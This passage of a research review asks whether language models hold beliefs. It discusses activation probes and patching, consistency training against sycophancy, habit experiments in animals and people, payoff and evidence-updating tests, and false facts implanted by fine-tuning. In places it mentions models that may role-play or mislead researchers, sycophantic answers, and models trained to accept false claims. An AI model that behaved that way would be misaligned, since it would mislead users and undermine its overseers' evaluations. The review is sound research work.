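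The estimated values are the weakest part of this measurement. Okcu and colleagues fitted them separately before and after reasoning. The values fitted before reasoning predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves in new states, where guessing among the four moves would get 25%, while those fitted afterwards predicted 45.2%. Some of the fall in the gap could therefore come from a better estimate of the values. The drop in how precisely the probes located the model is also ambiguous, because the later probes used activations from the end of the reasoning. The model had no particular need to encode its position again there, since the grid was still in its prompt.

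The model's own reports are easier to interpret. In separate runs, the researchers asked it about the same grid, for example whether there was a wall to its left. They describe three steps at which it correctly reported that a direction was blocked but had chosen that direction anyway. They picked these steps as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often this happens. But the researchers also tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned, and found 161 points at which it switched from a good move to a worse one. In 66 of these, all six of its reports about the current state were correct both before and after the switch, so describing the grid correctly evidently did not guarantee a sensible move.

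Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the model's move. They added one sentence to the reasoning, saying that the model's second choice was correct. That choice became the first in every case where the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where it had given it at least 0.95. Editing activations near the end of the reasoning had much less effect. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same as adding a random direction of equal size. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases.

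The researchers had chosen this spot because they could decode from it how settled the model's choice was. That is different from which move it had chosen, so their failure to control the move is less surprising. They point out that the information might still contribute to the decision, since editing other layers or using other kinds of edit might have worked. Their results are a reason not to assume that a model acts on whatever a probe finds.

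### Competing answers inside a model

Activation edits look more powerful in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B questions with two competing answers. For example, they might tell the model that according to the BBC the capital of France is New York, and then ask it for the capital of France. The model reasoned in writing before it answered.

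To measure how strongly each answer figured in the model's reasoning, the researchers took an activation from one point in the reasoning and inserted it in place of the "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They let the model continue the sentence and checked whether it mentioned Paris or New York. They repeated this over many positions and layers, and defined an answer's "belief dominance" as the share of continuations that mentioned it. The measure reflects more than whether a word appears in the prompt. When a prompt mentioned the false answer only in passing, as in "New York is a city", the true answer typically led by 0.34 in Gemma, but when the prompt asserted the false answer, the false answer led by 0.35.

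The researchers then tried to steer the models by adding an activation that encoded the answer the model had not chosen. They added it at regular intervals while the model reasoned and stopped just before the final answer. On factual questions, the steering succeeded in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model and on which answer they amplified. On a second task, working out what a pronoun referred to, it succeeded in 67.3% to 82.6% of cases.

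They counted a success whenever the difference between the two answers' scores moved in the intended direction by any amount. By that standard, an edit with no systematic effect would succeed about half the time, and a successful edit might leave the model's answer unchanged. Okcu and colleagues counted a success only when the model switched to one particular move. The two studies' results on the power of activation edits may therefore be much closer than the success rates of 85.4% and 3.6% make them look.

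The result most relevant to consistency concerns models' reports about themselves. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues labelled questions 1, 2 or 3 according to whether the dominance of one answer was low, medium or high. They showed a model 30 labelled examples without saying what the labels meant, then asked it to label new questions. On factual questions, accuracy was 42% to 54%, compared with 33% by chance. The researchers then inserted an activation that encoded a false answer, without changing the question's text. Gemma rated the false answer's dominance as high in 47% of cases, up from 17%.

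In Gemma, the same kind of internal change affected both the answer and a report about the model's own state, though nobody had trained the model to make these agree. This is some evidence that a shared representation can arise without consistency training. But Llama's labels on the pronoun task were barely better than chance, and inserting an activation had no effect on them.

It is also doubtful that the state is a belief. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues count as a belief any representation of a concept that arises in response to the input and affects what the model writes next. An activation that encodes New York may only make that concept more active, which would make the model more likely to say "New York" and to rate it as prominent. A person can keep thinking of New York without believing that it is the capital of France.

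### When training shapes the internal state itself

In all of these studies, the researchers examined activations that nobody had trained directly. Activation consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues developed, does train them, by minimising

$$\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{t,l}(\text{with cue}) - h^{\text{orig}}_{t,l}(\text{plain})\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $h_{t,l}$ is the activation at token $t$ and layer $l$, and "orig" refers to the model before training. The average covers only the stretch of text at the end that both prompts share. The training makes the model produce for itself the activations that a researcher would otherwise have to patch in.

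Activation consistency training never scores the model's answers, yet it reduced sycophancy about as well as training the model to give the same answers with and without the cue. This is good evidence that the activations help to produce the answers. But if researchers later found that the two prompts produced similar activations, they would learn only that the training had worked, so the argument from optimisation applies inside the model as well. Researchers could apply the same idea by training a model to have similar activations when it describes itself and when it acts. That similarity would then be about as weak evidence of a belief as Llama's agreement on the requests that Pres and colleagues used for training.

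Checking a different part of the network may not solve the problem. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two methods of the same type. One matches the activations inside the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. The other matches the attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. Training on any one of the three internal targets also brought the other two closer to matching, and all three methods changed the model's activations in similar directions. A researcher who trained one internal target and then checked another would therefore probably be checking something the training had also changed.

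Irpan and colleagues found that training on outputs made Gemma 3 4B answer more consistently but moved its activations for the two versions of a prompt further apart. Gautam and colleagues found that this kind of training changed activations in a direction unrelated to that of the internal methods in some parts of the network, and roughly opposite to it in deeper layers. So two models can become similarly resistant to misleading cues through different internal changes, and we can't tell from their answers alone which change took place.

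Patching can still be informative when a model's activations have been a training target, because it measures what the activations do rather than how similar they are. Gautam and colleagues took questions that an internally trained model answered correctly but on which the original model had followed a wrong suggestion. Copying a single middle-layer activation from the trained model into the original recovered 78% of the improvement. The corresponding test for a belief about the model's own conduct would be to patch in a trained state and measure its effect on statements and actions that the training had never covered.

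### Why internal findings need behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that even if such a test succeeded, and changing one state changed both what a model says and what it does, that state might not be a belief. Their main example is acceptance, a notion they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept something is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A general who thinks it unlikely that the enemy has had reinforcements may still plan a campaign on the assumption that it has, give orders accordingly and tell her officers that the enemy is strong. Her acceptance is a single state that explains both her words and her orders, and it may fit well with her other assumptions.

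According to Friedman and Duede, philosophers distinguish acceptance from belief in two ways. Acceptance varies with the context and the stakes, while belief stays much the same across contexts. The general, for example, would drop her assumption if someone asked her to bet her own money on it. Beliefs also respond to evidence. To find out whether she believes the assumption or only accepts it, we would have to see what she says and does in several settings, and a scan of her brain during the planning meeting wouldn't be enough.

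A probe has the same limitation if researchers build and test it in only one setting. It may detect that a model is treating a sentence as true without showing whether the model believes the sentence or only accepts it for the conversation. After Self-CTRL, Llama might have a single state that represents it as refusing certain requests, but rely on that state only while playing the part of an assistant. Patching the state during such a conversation would change both the rule Llama states and its refusals, just as it would if Llama had the belief.

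The effects of changing the context are harder to interpret in models than in people. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) says that models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of humans or animals, and that models readily respond to a description of a situation by role-playing. If a model gives a different answer after researchers change the scenario, it may have changed its belief, adopted a role or begun to mislead them. Friedman and Duede also mention philosophers who think that people's beliefs are fragmented, so that different contexts bring out different ones. On that view, a state that guides a model in only some contexts could still be a belief.

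Friedman and Duede's argument applies less strongly to patching than to probes, because patching already uses behaviour to find out what a state does. Guo and colleagues learned about Qwen's activations by watching its answers and explanations change. But they tested one kind of question at a time, and Friedman and Duede's argument is a reason to repeat such tests across settings with different stakes. The two want researchers to combine internal methods with tests of behaviour in many contexts, not to abandon them.

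Smolin and Wilder infer a single number from a model's answers. Researchers could train a probe to read that number from the model's activations, then alter the part of the activations that the probe relies on. Smolin and Wilder's formula predicts how much each decision should change when the number changes. If the stated probability, the decisions and the bets all changed by about the predicted amounts, the altered state would be functioning as a degree of belief, at least in that setting. If only the stated probability changed, the probe would have found something that affects the model's statements but not its actions.

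## Whether trained actions still respond to new evidence and new goals

A belief should change with new evidence, and it should lead to different actions when the goal changes. A model whose words perfectly match its actions could still fail both tests. After consistency training, it might keep saying that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and keep simulating flips at that rate, even after seeing a long run of tails. It might also keep choosing heads in a game that rewards wrong guesses.

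### Rats that keep pressing the lever

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food looks as if it wants the food and believes that pressing will produce it. The psychologists Adams and Dickinson devised a test of this called outcome devaluation, described in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018). Once the rat has learned to press, researchers make the food unattractive by letting the rat eat its fill or making it feel sick after eating. They then return it to the lever but give it no food there, so it can't learn anything new from the results of pressing. If it now presses less than it would for food it still wants, it must be combining what it learned about the lever with how it currently values the food.

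After moderate training, rats press a lever less once they no longer want the food it produces, but after extensive training they often keep pressing, as Adams reported in 1982. Psychologists call this a habit, meaning that the lever and its surroundings trigger the pressing regardless of what it achieves. The rat may still believe that pressing produces food, but the belief no longer controls the pressing. More training can therefore make an action more dependable but worse evidence of a belief.

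The effect of extra training varies. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training* reports that only mice with short training pressed less for a devalued reward. But in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less for it after drinking some. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats showed clear sensitivity to the value of the food after 16 sessions but not after two or eight.

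### Why people rarely show the effect

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported a similar result in people, who pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack and then ate one kind until they were sick of it. People who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it.

De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in people through extra training, including two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment. In one of the other three experiments, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists. Some had two practice trials for each warning signal and others had 33. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that wrist would receive no more shocks. They found no evidence in any of the five experiments that longer training made people less flexible.

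Two later replications of Tricomi's study also found that the length of training made no difference, but most people in both groups kept pressing for the unwanted snack. The researchers concluded that a single day was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many participants still wanted the snack because they could save it for later. They replaced the snacks with money and turned one reward into a loss. Among their 107 participants, three days of training had no more effect than one, but this time most people adjusted. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the new instructions.

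If researchers change the reward for an action and a model keeps choosing it as before, the model may have a habit, or it may not have registered the change. The researchers would have to check which, for example by asking the model what reward each action now brings.

Researchers can also change whether an action still produces its outcome, which tests sensitivity to evidence rather than to goals. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports that three days' training had no effect on this test either. People may form a habit but override it when they have time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people acted out of habit when forced to respond quickly, but adjusted when they had longer to prepare. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, a single session of about an hour produced inflexible responses on a task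 meant to measure habit separately from deliberate control. Even so, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* suggests that laboratory training is usually too short, too concentrated and too far removed from everyday surroundings to create strong habits.

Having to answer without reasoning first is the closest a language model comes to time pressure. When Okcu and colleagues let a model reason before each move in a grid, its moves fitted its estimated beliefs and values better. A model might therefore respond to a new goal only when it reasons first, so researchers should test it with and without reasoning.

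Nobody has shown that language models have a separate system for habits, as many psychologists think animals do. But consistency training could make a model inflexible even without one. In the coin experiment, the correct bias of a coin never changed, and the reward never depended on the model's goal. A model that ignored new evidence and new goals would have earned the same reward. Further training of this kind could raise the agreement score without making the model more flexible, or it could entrench a fixed pattern, as Africa and Mani found with sycophancy.

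### Following changed payoffs

Smolin and Wilder provide the best evidence on whether models adjust to new goals. They inferred a model's degree of belief $z$ about each case from 16 prompts, 12 of which keep the facts the same and change what is at stake.

Four of these prompts offer a bet. In the kidney disease setting, the model gains $r$ points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not. The average gain from accepting is $zr - (1-z)$, which is positive when

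$$z > \frac{1}{r+1}.$$

The researchers set $r$ to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A model that estimates a 15% chance that the patient is ill should accept the bets that offer 9 or 19 points and decline the ones that offer 2 or 4. Its estimate should stay at 15% throughout.

In another four prompts, the model is asked whether to screen the patient and told that missing a sick patient is $r$ times as bad as screening a healthy one. The last four prompts state the threshold directly. For the same $r$, the right decision is the same under all three wordings.

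To see whether models complied, Smolin and Wilder estimated the value of $z$ at which each model was equally likely to say yes or no. Of the three models they compared in detail, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the thresholds it was given, and its decisions hardly depended on the wording. Qwen3 32B did worse, and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B did worse still. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent screening decision. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be risk aversion rather than a mistake.

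In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of the three wordings in two of the three settings, then used it to predict decisions with the remaining wording in the remaining setting. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models, explaining roughly 60% to 80% of the variation, but were much less accurate for weaker models. Giving each case a second number did not noticeably improve the predictions for any model.

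Wilder explains in a blog essay why being predictable isn't enough for having beliefs. We can make sense of any behaviour by supposing strange enough beliefs and desires, so we need a standard for what a rational agent would do. The payoff test has such a standard, because the payoffs determine the 10% threshold. A model whose decisions switched at 40% would not meet that standard, even if its decisions were perfectly predictable.

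Smolin and Wilder also looked at what happens when a model's estimate changes. They had two models reason about the same case several times and answer questions after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities a model gave for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. A model's decisions were also generally easier to predict from probabilities given after the same reasoning than from those given after different reasoning, so its decisions tended to change along with its stated probabilities. But the facts of the case stayed the same, and the model could reread its reasoning before every answer, so this is only indirect evidence about how models respond to new information.

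Smolin and Wilder studied nine existing models and report no consistency training, so their results concern spontaneous consistency, unless the models' developers had already trained for it. The results still help in judging trained consistency, because they show that a capable model can pass the payoff test without being trained to make its words and actions agree. If such a model failed the test after consistency training, the training would probably be the cause.

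### Updating on new evidence

Other work is less encouraging about evidence. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, showed seven models some of a patient's measurements, such as blood glucose, and obtained a probability of diabetes, $p_1$. They then revealed the remaining measurements and obtained a second probability. They also had the model estimate how likely the new measurements would be if the patient had diabetes ($L_1$) and if not ($L_0$). By Bayes' theorem, the second probability should have been

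$$p_2^* = \frac{p_1 L_1}{p_1 L_1 + (1-p_1)L_0}.$$

The models' second answers differed from the calculated probability by as much as 30 percentage points on average. For every model except GPT-4o, the calculated probability predicted the real diagnosis better than the second answer did, so the gap is probably not just due to bad estimates of $L_1$ and $L_0$. For the same six models, the first answer also predicted the diagnosis better than the second, so the extra information made their answers worse.

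Pal and colleagues also had the models bet on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They gave each model the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its own beliefs. No model bet on the side favoured by its own stated probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time.

The market's probability is itself evidence, and the models saw it only when they bet, but updating on it shouldn't have changed which side they bet on. A model that thinks an event is 70% likely and sees a market price of 50% might reasonably move to 60%, and should then bet a smaller amount on the same side. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so they understood the task. When the researchers changed the formula for the value of winnings, the models mostly bet on the same side as before. They seem to have had a fairly stable way of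 betting that had little to do with the probabilities they stated.

These results are hard to reconcile with Smolin and Wilder's unless the models or the prompts explain the difference. Pal and colleagues tested older models, and on the diabetes task they required a one-letter answer with no reasoning. Smolin and Wilder asked for reasoning first, and their weaker models also did badly. Researchers could easily find out which difference matters by giving both sets of prompts to the same models, with and without reasoning.

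A model's own reasoning can also change what it should believe. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as its context grows. They wrote multiple-choice questions in which any option counts as correct, so that a model could not lose marks because a problem was too hard. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Further pretraining on code and mathematics made models more consistent, but it also increased the number of logical failures. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistency in a model's beliefs and superficial consistency don't necessarily go together.

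Rewarding a model for text that looks coherent could improve the text without making the model better at keeping track of what the text implies. Tsujimura and colleagues did not reward agreement between words and actions, so they don't show that consistency training has this effect.

### Facts that survive a challenge

Implanting false facts is another way to test whether training has produced something that works like a belief. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims in models, from plausible news to blatant errors such as an inverse cube law of gravity, then asked for estimates that depended on the claims only indirectly. A model that had learned to bake cakes at 450°F had to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out. The false law of gravity affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

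The fine-tuned models used most of the claims in this way. The models also kept to most of the claims when the researchers warned them that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. Extra reasoning made little difference. In one case, Qwen3-32B's reasoning included and discussed the usual advice to bake at 350°F, but still ended at 450°F. The models rarely reversed an initial conclusion in their reasoning.

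Slocum and colleagues count this resistance as a sign of deep belief. It shows that the claim is more than a phrase the model repeats when asked. But a belief should also give way to good enough evidence, and a model that no argument could move would get a perfect score for resistance. The fine-tuned models' resistance may have been reasonable, since they had been trained on thousands of documents that supported the claim and their opponent could offer only arguments. To distinguish belief from resistance to all evidence, researchers would have to vary the quality of the evidence and test whether better evidence made the model more likely to give up the claim.

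In a related test, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and checked whether the models kept the answers they were confident about more often than the ones they doubted. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that a model always held more firmly to answers it was more confident in, GPT-4o mini scored 0.88 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. Gemini's score on a set of difficult science questions was slightly negative. The challenge contained no evidence, so the test doesn't show whether a model can tell a good objection from a bad one.

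In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a model that would believe whatever its prompt stated as a fact. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, each document preceded by its claim in a special tag. They then put new claims in the tag. After training on 10,000 claims, the model answered simple questions by acting on the new claim, without citing the prompt, 86% of the time, up from 9% before training. It also used a claim to debug code and dismissed the truth as out of date.

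Changing the sentence in the tag changes both this model's statements and its actions, so in one sense it responds very well to new information. But it accepts false claims from the tag without evidence. It also abandoned its claims when challenged more often than models abandoned claims implanted by separate fine-tuning. It looks more like a model that has learned to treat the tag's contents as settled than one that weighs evidence.

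Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on a claim without mentioning the tag. The model mentioned the tag less, even on kinds of question the reward hadn't covered, and was more likely to maintain its claims when challenged. But they warn that this trained the model on one of their own measures of belief, which made that measure harder to trust. So they also checked whether the model's activations suggested words such as "false" and "wrong" while it answered. These words were about as rare for claims in the tag as for true statements, which is some evidence that the model wasn't internally treating the claims as false.

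Researchers can also ask a follow-up question whose answer should depend on whether the model believes what it just said. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) includes a guide for scoring the answers, which separates those that fit the earlier claim from those that contradict it or hedge. A model that stayed in character would also give answers that fit, so such answers don't rule out role-play.

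### Training agreement, then changing the facts

The obvious next experiment is to train a model for consistency, change the evidence or the payoffs, and see whether its statements and actions change as they should. The coins from Self-CTRL would suit this well. Suppose Llama has learned to flip a certain coin at 70% heads, and nobody has scored its statements about that coin. Researchers could tell it that there is an even chance that someone has swapped the coin for one that lands heads 20% of the time. The chance of heads on the next flip is then

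$$0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 45\%.$$

If they add that the coin has since landed tails three times in a row, a swap becomes much more likely and the chance of heads falls to about 23%. In separate conversations, they could ask the model for this probability, have it write the next flip many times, and offer it bets.

| What the model has heard | Chance of heads, in statement and flips | Bet that wins 1 point on heads and loses 1 on tails | Bet that wins 2 points on heads and loses 1 on tails |
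|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 70% | Accept | Accept |
| Even chance of a swap | 45% | Decline | Accept |
| Even chance of a swap, then three tails | 23% | Decline | Decline |

A model with two unconnected habits might change its stated probability and keep flipping at 70%, but it might also change both, because the news about the swap is in the prompt each time and each habit could respond to it separately. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving the same news about different coins. If the model had learned to flip a coin at 30% heads, the news should move it to 25%, not to the 45% that is right for the 70% coin. A model that relied only on the prompt would give the same answer for both coins. To get both right, the model has to combine the news with what it learned about each coin, in both its statements and its flips.

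An 8-billion-parameter model might fail because the arithmetic is too hard. Researchers should therefore run the same test on the model before consistency training, and on one trained directly on the correct biases. If all three models failed, the result would be little evidence about consistency training. Testing the model at several points during the training would also be useful. If its agreement score kept rising while its responses to new evidence got worse, the result would parallel Adams's result with rats.

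Beliefs about the model's own conduct need a different test, because learning that it usually complies with a request isn't a reason for Llama to start refusing it. The researchers could have Llama decide whether to handle a request itself or pass it to another model known to refuse half of such requests. Llama would earn points in one version if the request was answered, and in another if it was refused. A Llama that believed it always refused these requests should pass them on in the first version and keep them in the second, but describe itself the same way in both.

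None of the studies closest to this experiment both trained a model and then changed the evidence or the payoffs. Pres and colleagues trained models for agreement but changed neither afterwards. Guo and colleagues found that a trained model's explanations could follow a change in its behaviour, but that change was a side effect of the training, not a response to new evidence or a new goal. Smolin and Wilder changed the payoffs, but for models they had not trained.
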